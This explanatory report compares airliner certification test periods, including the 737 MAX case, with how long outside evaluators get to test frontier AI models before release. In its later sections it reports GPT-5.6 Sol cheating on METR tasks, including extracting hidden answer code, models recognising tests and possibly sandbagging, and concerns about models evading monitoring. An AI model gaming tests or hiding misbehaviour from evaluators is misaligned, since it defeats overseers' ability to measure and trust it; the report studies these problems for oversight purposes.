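A maker has five years to get a large aeroplane certified by EASA under the safety rules in force when it applied. For other types, the period is three years. A maker can obtain a longer period by showing, when it applies, that its product needs one. The US rule, 14 CFR 21.17, sets the same periods.

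Under the rules in EASA's collection, a maker that runs out of time can submit a new application and meet the requirements in force on that date, or ask for an extension. With an extension, it chooses a new reference date for the requirements, no more than five years before the new certification date.

Suppose a maker applied in January 2020 and now expects its certificate in June 2027. If it extends its application, its reference date can be no earlier than June 2022, so the aircraft must meet any relevant rule that took effect between January 2020 and the reference date. This could mean redesign and more tests. The time limit therefore gives the maker a reason to finish sooner, but does not ensure that it tests for longer.

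### How the minimum fits into a whole programme

The 300-hour minimum is about 6 per cent of the more than 4,800 hours that the 777-9 fleet had flown by July 2026, and less than 12 per cent of the A350-900's 2,600 hours. The 737-7 flew only 686 hours, so its 150-hour minimum is about 22 per cent of its total. The required hours are not necessarily extra flying, because some hours can serve two purposes.

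One aircraft flying eight hours a day would complete the 150-hour minimum in 19 days, and the law sets no minimum number of weeks. Abolishing the rule would barely shorten a programme that lasts a year or more. Most of that time goes to specific demonstrations, each of which ends when the regulator accepts the result, however many hours it took. A manufacturer that flew 5,000 hours but never demonstrated a safe take-off after an engine failure would still not have a certificate.

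EASA drew the same distinction when it consulted on its 2024 memorandum. A tutor at the Empire Test Pilots' School worried that the first major incident with the new vertical take-off aircraft would be a loss of control, for example from uneven thrust. EASA replied that the required hours are for judging the maturity of the design in regular operation, and that manufacturers must demonstrate critical failures separately.

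Under the aviation rule, the 300 hours have a narrow purpose, the aircraft must be close to the one airlines will receive, and the flying must resemble airline operations. Without these conditions, a manufacturer could easily meet the requirement by flying a prototype in calm cruise. Even with them, regulators rely on the separate list of demonstrations to cover the emergencies that 300 ordinary hours would probably never include.

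## How long frontier models are tested before release

Reported test periods for frontier models range from less than a week to six months. The longest was for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. For the models OpenAI released in 2025, the longest period in the table below is three weeks.

Some of the figures come from the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). Other outlets summarised it, including The Decoder in *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* and ChainCatcher in *British media* (2025). Other figures come from evaluators, mainly METR. The rest are answers that AI companies gave in 2025 to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology and grades AI companies on safety. In the table, "longest" means the longest continuous access that any one outside evaluator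 had.

| Model | Release | Who tested | Length | Final version? | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI staff or outside testers | 6 months | Unclear | Financial Times, via The Decoder |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 1 week | No, an earlier checkpoint | METR |
| o3 | April 2025 | Some testers | Less than 1 week | Near-final, according to OpenAI | Financial Times, via ChainCatcher |
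| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | Unclear | The Decoder |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | External evaluators | 1 week | Unclear | Charnock and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Unnamed outside groups | Longest: over 3 and up to 5 weeks | A preview version | Google DeepMind, to the Future of Life Institute |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Unnamed outside groups | Longest: over 5 weeks | Yes, in the last round | xAI, to the Future of Life Institute |
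| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Nine outside groups | Longest: over 2 and up to 3 weeks | Early checkpoints and final candidates | OpenAI, to the Future of Life Institute |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | 1 week or less | No, pre-release snapshots | Charnock and colleagues; Future of Life Institute |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | From the fourth day | METR |
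| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 (preview) | METR | Not stated | Yes | METR (2026) |

Most rows in the table show how long outside testers had access to a model and exclude the developer's own testing. The fair comparison in aviation is therefore with the FAA crews' share of the test flying, rather than the manufacturer's whole flight-test campaign.

### The Financial Times report and OpenAI's reply

On 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they had recently had only days to evaluate new models. According to ZDNET's account of the article, which the game-security company JikGuard reprinted as *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), they would normally have expected several months. They said that OpenAI had allowed six months for GPT-4, and that they had found worrying capabilities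 only after two months.

The sources also complained that the tests had become less thorough, and blamed competition for the hurry. OpenAI was putting less time and fewer resources into reducing risks, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One person who was testing o3 said that testing had been more thorough when the technology mattered less, and called the change "reckless". City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do.

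OpenAI had committed to checking whether someone could adapt its models for misuse, such as developing biological weapons. This takes custom data, further training and outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini mentioned a result for a specially trained GPT-4o but none for any newer model. A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints that it then developed further.

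OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI described the checkpoints as nearly identical to the released models. It also said that no standard requires further training as part of a test, that it follows best practice, and that it documents its methods openly.

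None of these answers includes a different number of days. OpenAI defended the shorter testing instead of denying it, which makes the sources' basic claim more credible. Automation is a fair defence where the same tests are run on each new model, because many copies of the model can be tested at once. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about biological misuse, because someone still has to prepare the data and the experts have to judge the results.

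Eight people's accounts are good evidence that testing time at OpenAI had fallen, but weaker evidence of how far, because the people were anonymous and the summaries do not say how many days each of them had. Some retellings also broadened the claim. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) reported that OpenAI had gone from months to "just days", whereas ChainCatcher wrote that the o3 launch plan left *some* testers less than a week.

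The word "some" matters because METR had longer, with three weeks to evaluate o3 before release, according to The Decoder. If those weeks ended with the launch on 16 April, METR had already had the model for about 16 days when the Financial Times article appeared. Both accounts can be true of different testers. METR still said the evaluation took "a relatively short time" and that it had used only simple software to run the model as an agent, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

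### Company answers to the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute published companies' answers about the longest continuous access any external evaluator had to a model before deployment. OpenAI reported more than two weeks and at most three, Google DeepMind more than three weeks and at most five, and xAI more than five weeks. The institute listed no external testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The Chinese developer Z.ai said it had worked with a state research academy, but the institute listed no duration.

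The companies reported these periods themselves, and some are easier to check than others. OpenAI named nine outside groups, including METR, the UK AI Security Institute and a team at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, so a sceptic could ask any of them. Google DeepMind and xAI did not name their evaluators, which makes their testing periods, the two longest in the survey, the hardest to verify.

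xAI's answer is less specific than the table suggests. The institute listed it under Grok 4, but it describes the access that xAI "has shared externally", which could include other models. It also gives no upper limit, so "more than five weeks" might mean six weeks or six months.

A company's longest window may be much longer than its typical one. If one of OpenAI's nine groups had GPT-5 for 18 days and the other eight had it for four days each, OpenAI could correctly answer "more than two weeks", although the average would be under six days. The survey answer is therefore compatible with what the Financial Times's sources said about o3 four months before GPT-5 came out. Even the longest window, at most 15 business days, was shorter than the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice.

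Limits on use can also make a testing window less useful than its length suggests. Evaluators working with Google DeepMind and xAI could send more queries than ordinary customers but still had caps, such as a limit on tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per day. In its test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed up to 32 million tokens for each attempt at a task, and its main check for cheating covered 385 attempts. If every attempt had used its full allowance, the total would have been about 12.3 billion tokens, which would take more than 12 days under a hypothetical cap of one billion a day. The real total was probably much lower, because the model gained little from going beyond five million tokens per attempt, but an evaluator with a tight cap could still spend much of a two-week window waiting.

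### One evaluation counted several ways

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR's report on the model includes a dated log, so readers can check what "two weeks" meant in practice.

OpenAI gave METR an early checkpoint on 4 November and a newer one on 7 November. On 11 November it told METR to treat the newer one as final. The next day it warned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November and published the report on 19 November.

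| Counting from | Days to the draft | Days to publication |
|---|---|---|
| First access, 4 November | 10 | 15 |
| Access to the checkpoint later declared final, 7 November | 7 | 12 |
| Word that it was final, 11 November | 3 | 8 |
| Bug warning, 12 November | 2 | 7 |

METR collected the results in its report after the bug warning, except those that clearly refer to an early checkpoint. It therefore had at most seven days to collect its main results, and perhaps only two to collect those in the draft. OpenAI could still truthfully say that METR had tested the model for two weeks.

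The earlier days of testing helped METR judge the final version, because it studied many failed attempts by an early checkpoint and found seven tasks that were faulty or unclear. METR's main measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Excluding those seven tasks raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, too small a change to affect METR's conclusions. The model also failed all ten attempts at two long programming projects, six of them made with an early checkpoint, so the difference between versions hardly mattered there. It would have mattered more if METR had tried only the early checkpoint and it had failed.

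Two weeks was also easier to defend for this model than for an entirely new one, because METR had evaluated GPT-5 in August and now had to judge whether Codex-Max was a small step beyond it. Part of that judgement rested on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not independently verified. METR sent its questions on 5 November and received the most critical answers on 10 November, halfway between first access and the draft.

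OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says it understood the review as a check for confidential information and changed no conclusions because of it. The log is probably reliable, since a company trying to make itself look good would be unlikely to add the late version change and the bug.

Uncertainty about dates may also explain why Charnock and colleagues give two figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They write in one place that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with the model, and in another that external evaluators had one week, citing the same Anthropic document for both. The Future of Life Institute dates the UK institute's access to an early snapshot to 22 September 2025, and Anthropic released the model on 29 September. If access began on 22 September, the UK institute had exactly seven days before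 the launch, or less if it had to deliver its findings beforehand. These dates don't establish how long Apollo had, so the figure can safely be given only as "one week or less".

### Which release the testing came before

The end of a test period can be as uncertain as its start. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 but first released it only to a small group of trusted partners. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the US government had asked for this limited preview, and OpenAI planned to make the model generally available in the following weeks. Any tests in those weeks came after the first release but before the general one, so a developer could count them to report a longer test period, while a critic could exclude them.

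Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has no general release date from which to measure testing time. R&D World reported that Anthropic published a 245-page system card, a document describing a model and its tests, but decided against general release because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Google DeepMind's survey answer for Gemini 2.5 Pro named the version "Preview 05-06". Google had offered developers a preview under that name in May 2025, a month before general release, so "pre-deployment" in the answer may not mean before anyone outside Google could use the model.

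Use inside the company starts earlier still. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external safety tests of GPT-5 finished after it had deployed the model widely among its own staff. xAI said its external tests finished before wide internal deployment. A rule about public release is enough to stop customers from misusing a model, but METR points out that a model could speed up AI research dangerously, or escape its developer's control, before any customer has it. For those risks, the relevant test period ends when the developer's own staff start to use the model.

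Some outside work that looks like pre-release testing happens after launch. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and in March METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on whether the model might sabotage work. METR reviewed versions of the report dated 11 February and 3 March. Because this work followed the release, the time spent on it should not go into a table of pre-release access.

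The publication date of an evaluation report is a poor guide to how long the testing lasted. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR lists 15 model evaluation reports and marks 12 as partnerships with developers. It dates the report on Claude Opus 5.5 to 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic launched the model, so at least some of the work preceded the launch. The report on Claude 3.7 is from April 2025, more than a month after Anthropic released that model. Neither date shows when METR's access began.

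METR had access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the GPT-5.6 family, along with a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. It still could not reliably measure the length of task that the model could complete half the time, because the model often cheated on the tests. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. More days of testing would have allowed more attempts, but METR would still have had to decide how to score the cheating.

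### Whether test periods are getting shorter

According to OpenAI, outside testers had GPT-5 for three weeks at most, roughly a ninth of the six months that people described for GPT-4. The comparison is imperfect because the six months may have included testing by staff. But even if outsiders had GPT-4 for only half of that time, three weeks is less than a quarter as long.

GPT-4's testing period may have been unusually long. The table has no entries between March 2023 and February 2025, so it doesn't show whether testing times fell gradually or all at once after a single slow release. The Financial Times's sources said that several months had been normal, which suggests GPT-4 was not an exception, but the only earlier testing period that summaries of the article give for a named model is GPT-4's six months.

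Testing times showed no clear trend in 2025. METR had one week with GPT-4.5 in February, three weeks with o3 in April and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. External evaluators had a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and a week or less with Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind and xAI each supplied only one answer, which is not enough to establish a trend. Good evidence supports the sharp drop at OpenAI, but not a continuing decline across the industry.

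METR has also begun work that is not tied to a pre-release access window for a particular model. It lists two risk assessment exercises in 2026, one from February to March and another from August to October, separately from its reports on particular models. It now proposes that developers work with it to produce evidence about how they use AI internally. In its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, it argued that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether models are merely learning to evade monitoring, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Because such exercises are not tied to a launch, they can last for months without delaying one, but they also do not guarantee that outsiders will have enough time with any particular model before customers get it.

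## Estimating the time an AI evaluation needs

Running the model usually takes up a small part of the time an evaluation needs. Suppose an external evaluator tests how well a new model completes software projects on its own, using 200 tasks and giving the model five two-hour attempts at each. That makes 2,000 model-hours, but 100 copies running in parallel can finish in 20 hours. Each of the 1,000 runs produces a transcript of everything the model wrote and did. If people read a tenth of the transcripts at an hour each, they need 100 skilled working hours, which is more than three days for a team of four. Before the main run, someone also has to choose the tests and get them working. An estimate of the days needed should therefore start with the work people have to do and the order they have to do it in.

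### What each step takes

Choosing tests from an existing collection takes hours, but designing new ones can take weeks because someone must write each task, build a way to score it and measure its difficulty. METR measures difficulty by the time a skilled person needs, and gets most of those times from contractors who complete the tasks. Several contractors can work at once, but a 20-hour task still takes each of them about 20 hours. This work does not require the new model, so evaluators can do it before the access window opens, except for tests they find they need only after seeing how the model behaves.

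Adapting the tests means connecting the test software to the developer's systems, setting up the tools the model may use and deciding how much text it may produce in a run. Information from the developer helps with this work, but more copies of the model don't. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's software for running models as coding agents. An early checkpoint also helps, because most of the connections should still work when the final version arrives. Pre-release evaluators typically work on development checkpoints anyway, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026).

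A trial run on a few tasks shows what is broken, and AI can speed up the repairs. Anthropic disclosed in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 that its staff, under time pressure, had used the model extensively to debug the tests used to evaluate it. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence the tests. It did not think Opus 4.6 posed a significant risk of this, but warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand. An evaluator who lets the tested model repair the tests should use some of the time saved to review its changes.

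Elicitation is the hardest step to schedule, because evaluators can't tell how much better the model could do. On one of Anthropic's automated tests, an experimental version of the agent software more than doubled Opus 4.6's performance. METR tried two alternatives to its usual agent software on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and both seemed to do worse. An evaluator who stops after one set-up can't know whether another would do better. Evaluators can run several set-ups at once, but they have to read the results of each attempt before they can improve on it. A developer can shorten this step by sharing the techniques that worked for its own staff.

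Running copies in parallel does the most to shorten the main run, but some runs still have to be spread out or done in sequence. Anthropic ran a set of 89 tasks 15 times each, 1,335 runs in all, but split them into three batches at different times so that temporary conditions would distort the score less. In another investigation, it launched 20 AI auditors at once, pooled their findings, had a model propose 20 new lines of inquiry and repeated the cycle about 50 times. The rounds had to run in sequence because each one built on the findings of the last.

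Extra runs also add less information than their number suggests. The uncertainty in an average score comes partly from which tasks happen to be in the set and partly from luck between runs. Let B be the variance in success rates between tasks, W the average variance between runs of the same task, n the number of tasks and k the number of runs per task. Then:

variance of the average score = B/n + W/(n × k)

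Suppose the model succeeds half the time, with B = 0.15 and W = 0.10. The standard error, which is the square root of this variance, is 2.9 percentage points for 200 tasks with five runs each. Raising the runs to 20 per task takes another 6,000 model-hours and reduces the error only to 2.8 points. Doubling the number of tasks instead, still with five runs each, reduces it to 2.1 points. METR likewise attributes much of the uncertainty in its estimates to the choice of tasks.

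AI can take over some of the reading. METR ran a monitor based on GPT-5 over 385 runs of Codex-Max to look for cheating. It flagged 27 runs, and people who read those judged 14 to be real cheating. Counting the 14 as failures cut METR's main estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. At the same rates, a monitor would flag about 70 of the 1,000 runs in the invented evaluation, and about 36 of those would be real cheating. A random tenth of the transcripts would contain only about four of the 36. METR's monitor had caught 95 per cent of known cheating by other models, but a new kind of cheating might escape it, so evaluators still need to read some transcripts that it does not flag.

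Someone also has to read the failed runs, because the task itself may be faulty. METR called its own check for faulty tasks highly biased because it covered only failed runs, and removing tasks that the model failed tends to raise its score.

After repairs, evaluators rerun the affected tasks and read the new transcripts. A new checkpoint adds more time, because it can put every earlier result in doubt. Evaluators can limit the added time by repeating only part of the work. The UK AI Security Institute did its main testing of Opus 4.6 on an early snapshot and later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model.

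Evaluators then write up the results and let the developer respond. For Codex-Max, the developer took up to three working days to respond, and more computing power would not have shortened the wait.

### The same job in five days and in twenty

Four people working eight hours a day have 160 hours in five business days and 640 hours in 20. The table divides those hours for the invented evaluation. Apart from the 100 hours of reading, the figures are rough guesses, and a real evaluator should replace them with figures from its own records.

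| Step | Hours in a 5-day plan | Hours in a 20-day plan |
|---|---|---|
| Choose tests and design new ones | 8 | 160 |
| Adapt the tests to the model | 24 | 40 |
| Debug | 20 | 40 |
| Elicit | 12 | 80 |
| Supervise the main run | 8 | 8 |
| Read transcripts | 40 | 100 |
| Repair and rerun | 8 | 60 |
| Write up | 28 | 56 |
| Deal with the developer's comments | 12 | 20 |
| Spare | 0 | 76 |
| Total | 160 | 640 |

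Both plans include all 1,000 runs, so a reader who saw only the number of tasks and runs could not tell the two evaluations apart. To fit into five days, the team drops:

- all the new tasks, so it relies entirely on tests it already had
- most of the elicitation, leaving time for one quick attempt
- 60 of the 100 transcripts
- most repairs, so it excludes many broken tasks from the results instead of running them again
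- nearly all the developer's time to respond, which shrinks from three days to a few hours
- any allowance for a new checkpoint.

Under the 20-day plan, the team needs 544 hours to produce a draft, which takes it to the end of day 17. The developer then has three days to respond. The team's 76 spare hours all fall within those three days, so none are available before the draft is due. If a new checkpoint arrived on day 15, repeating the main run and reading 100 new transcripts would take more than three days, and the developer would get the draft after the window had closed.

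Doubling the team to eight would cut the total time by less than half, from 20 days to 11 and a half at best, because the eight people could produce a draft in eight and a half days but the developer would still need three. Preparing in advance would cost less than adding people. If the original team chose and designed its tests before the window opened, it would need five fewer days of access.

Charnock and colleagues similarly argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they rely on basic prompting, public benchmarks and tools they already have. Such testing can still provide some confidence, and it fits a developer's release deadline. Longer windows allow more thorough elicitation. They can also prevent false alarms about dangerous capabilities, which gives developers their own reason to allow more time.

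Charnock and colleagues weigh this against the staff that a developer must assign to a longer evaluation, the possible delay to the release, and the risk that the model changes during the window. Such a change can cancel much of the benefit.

The paper's assessment is based on published evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts. It does not compare what the same evaluators found in a short window and in a long one, so its evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for the size.

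Charnock and colleagues also suggest that a developer who cannot offer more days could partly compensate with richer information. But they warn that extensive information is less valuable in a short window, because evaluators are unlikely to get through it all. The two points are compatible if the developer is selective about what it shares. A short guide to the best agent set-up could save evaluators days, while reading thousands of pages of internal test records could take up the whole window.

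### What evaluators have blamed on time

METR's complaint about a lack of time concerned o3. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) gives the length of METR's work as 15 days, which matches the three weeks reported by The Decoder if OpenAI counted working days. OpenAI also summarised a criticism that tests of a fully trained model allow outsiders to give only limited assurances, and that outsiders may also need to test models during development. More days just before launch would not address this criticism.

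In later reports, METR gave other reasons for the limits of its evaluations. It cited "infrastructure reasons" for not comparing different agent software for Codex-Max on exactly the same tasks. It also did not assess whether the model might sabotage work at OpenAI, partly because a convincing answer might need much closer collaboration with the developer. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the main obstacle was cheating, which METR detected more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

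Apollo Research gave the clearest statement about the time an evaluation needs, in a summary it wrote with Anthropic. It received an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. Preliminary tests revealed no egregious misalignment, but the model's outputs often included remarks that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment and said that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

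The UK AI Security Institute reported findings on Opus 4.6 after three working days of testing. It looked for attempts to sabotage AI safety research and found none. The limitations it listed included the small number of scenarios, the possibility that sabotage is extremely rare, and the model's ability to recognise tests. The short testing period probably contributed to the small number of scenarios, but the institute did not say so.

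The evaluators named time as a problem in two of these five evaluations. They may have complained less in public than they would have in private, because OpenAI had to approve METR's reports on Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the statements by Apollo and the UK institute appeared in Anthropic's document. Even so, the reasons they gave suggest that more time alone would have left several of the gaps open.

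### Work that does not fit before a release

Some questions, such as whether AI helps beginners do hazardous laboratory work, take longer to answer than a developer is likely to allow before a launch. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. About half were randomly assigned to use only the internet, and the rest to use AI models as well. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five laboratory tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

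In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, AI raised success on a typical task by an estimated factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. These results make a very large effect unlikely, but do not show whether there was a modest one.

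The trial had so few completions that it could easily have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. By the usual sample-size formula, each group would need a little over 300 people to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

The 39 sessions would take 19.5 eight-hour days, almost all of the EU code's 20 business days, not counting the time needed to recruit and train participants and analyse the results. Longer sessions would not shorten the trial much, because some of the laboratory procedures take several days. Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 that month, so the mid-2025 models in the trial were no longer the newest.

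Tests on a computer are much faster than laboratory trials but do not measure the same thing. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI help raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. This does not contradict the laboratory trial, because the tasks were different, but an evaluator who had only the computer results might well have expected a larger effect in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues found. Researchers can run laboratory trials separately from any release and use them to judge how much weight to give the faster tests.

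Once a release is near, there is also too little time to build new long tasks for capable models. In November 2025 METR had very few tasks that would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. It gave five examples, of which two were hypothetical and three were at different stages of completion. To estimate the highest score its collection could measure, METR combined the best result any model had achieved on each task. This composite model scored about ten hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven faulty tasks. METR considered both figures too high because they were based on the luckiest attempt at each task.

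Seven months later, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached the limits of the collection. METR calculated one estimate that counted cheating as failure, one that counted it as success, and a third that left out the cheating runs. Leaving them out removed all the data for several informative long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than a year of continuous work. Running the short tasks more times would hardly narrow that range.

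Suppose METR wanted 30 new tasks of 40 hours each, and three people to complete each task to establish its length. The attempts alone would take 3,600 hours, or 90 working weeks for one person. Thirty contractors could finish them in three weeks, but only after someone had written the tasks and checked that they worked. An evaluator has to build such tasks between releases and pay for the work before knowing which model they will be used to test.

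### When a model recognises the test

More days of testing help less if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The UK institute found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11.0 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked each model which of two conversations was a test, Opus 4.6 was right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for Opus 4.5 and 50 per cent for guessing. Counting only how often the models mentioned being evaluated would therefore have wrongly suggested that the newer one was worse at recognising tests.

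Extra runs are a good way to detect behaviour that is merely rare. If a model sabotages work once in 1,000 opportunities, 3,000 runs give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten, the evaluator would need 30,000 runs for the same chance, which is expensive but possible. If the model recognises every test, no number of runs is enough. Recognition probably also depends on the scenario, so repeating an unconvincing scenario 30,000 times might still reveal nothing.

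Evaluators could make better use of extra time by building scenarios that the model cannot distinguish from real work, or by examining the model's internals if the developer lets them. Anthropic identified internal signals in Opus 4.6 linked to awareness of being tested, suppressed them and observed how the model then behaved. An evaluator who can only send the model text and read its answers could not do this, however much time they had. Charnock and colleagues similarly say that some hidden flaws are easier to find with access to a model's internals.

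Capability tests have a related weakness, because a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly. METR expected that Codex-Max could recognise its tasks fairly easily. It examined 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning and found no sign of deliberate failure, but it called this evidence weak. In an earlier check, the monitor it used for part of this work had caught 79 per cent of artificial examples. METR hoped to examine the reasoning from all its main runs in future, which would be easier with a longer evaluation window. The value of examining it would still depend on whether the model's written reasoning reveals what it is trying to do.

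METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more about a later model that showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Twenty days of good behaviour would be consistent with either a safer model or one that hides its misbehaviour better.

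## Recognising schedule pressure in airliner programmes

Schedule pressure is the influence of a launch or delivery date on what people test, how deeply they test it, or how they judge the results. It may not show in the length of the test period. Boeing flight-tested the 737 MAX 8 for just over 13 months, about two months less than Airbus took with the A350-900, a completely new design. The FAA certified the MAX 8 on 8 March 2017. A Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

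In both accidents a faulty sensor triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software that was new to the 737. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in certain conditions. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. When that sensor gave false readings, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight, while the pilots tried to raise it.

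Much of the evidence about Boeing's schedule comes from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, in which they received about 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen formal interviews. The emails and minutes quoted in the report are stronger evidence than its conclusions about Boeing's motives.

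### Boeing's targets for the MAX

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo, and the committee found "tremendous financial pressure" on the programme. Managers had targets for the schedule, costs and how little retraining pilots would need.

In 2012 Boeing installed countdown clocks for the 737 MAX programme in the conference room where senior managers held performance reviews and technical review boards. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, called the clocks an "excitement generator" but acknowledged that they also reminded staff of the schedule. After the first flight, Boeing gave the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, restricted stock options in appreciation of his work. Because the clocks counted down to the aircraft's first power-up and first flight, they are good evidence of pressure on design and assembly but weaker evidence of pressure on the flight tests that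 followed.

Boeing also cut 2,000 staff hours from the avionics regression tests, which check that a change to the electronics has not broken something that worked before. It considered cutting another 3,000 staff hours of flight-test support and 8,000 connected with an engineering simulator. One full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so the confirmed cut was small for an airliner programme. The committee gives cost, not the delivery date, as the reason.

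In December 2011 Boeing agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price for each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191 aircraft, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and almost $400 million. Teal told the committee that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective".

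This target affected what Boeing put in the aircraft. In 2013 engineers discussed adding synthetic airspeed, a calculated speed that pilots could use if the normal instruments failed. A Boeing technical pilot warned that making it standard would probably jeopardise the training target, and management rejected it because of cost and training. The House committee thought synthetic airspeed might have given the Lion Air crew another clue that a sensor had failed. The documents link this safety decision to a commercial promise more clearly than they link any safety decision to the launch date.

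### How MCAS changed during the programme

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee cites the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international review completed in October 2019, for this figure. In June 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They warned in their minutes that calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In 2015 a Boeing employee who acted for the FAA asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS.

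The MAX first flew in January 2016. Two months later Leverkuhn and Teal approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed, so that the aircraft would meet FAA requirements for its behaviour near a stall. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

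After the redesign, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed or if several parts failed at once. In December 2018 it acknowledged to the FAA that it had run several tests only on the earlier version. Teal told the committee that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom he supervised.

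The problem came up again in June 2016, after a test flight on which MCAS worked against the pilot's adjustments. An employee acting for the FAA raised concerns about false sensor readings, and another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, but recognised that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. Boeing's test pilots were prominent among those who discounted the concerns.

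### Whether more flying would have prevented the accidents

The flight tests exposed repeated activation about nine months before certification. Boeing had more than eleven months between the redesign and certification to repeat the failure analysis, but did not do so. A lack of flight testing or time therefore does not explain the omission. Schedule pressure could still have contributed, because a new analysis might have delayed certification by forcing Boeing to add a second sensor or more training. But the committee's main findings do not include a document in which someone decided against the analysis for that reason.

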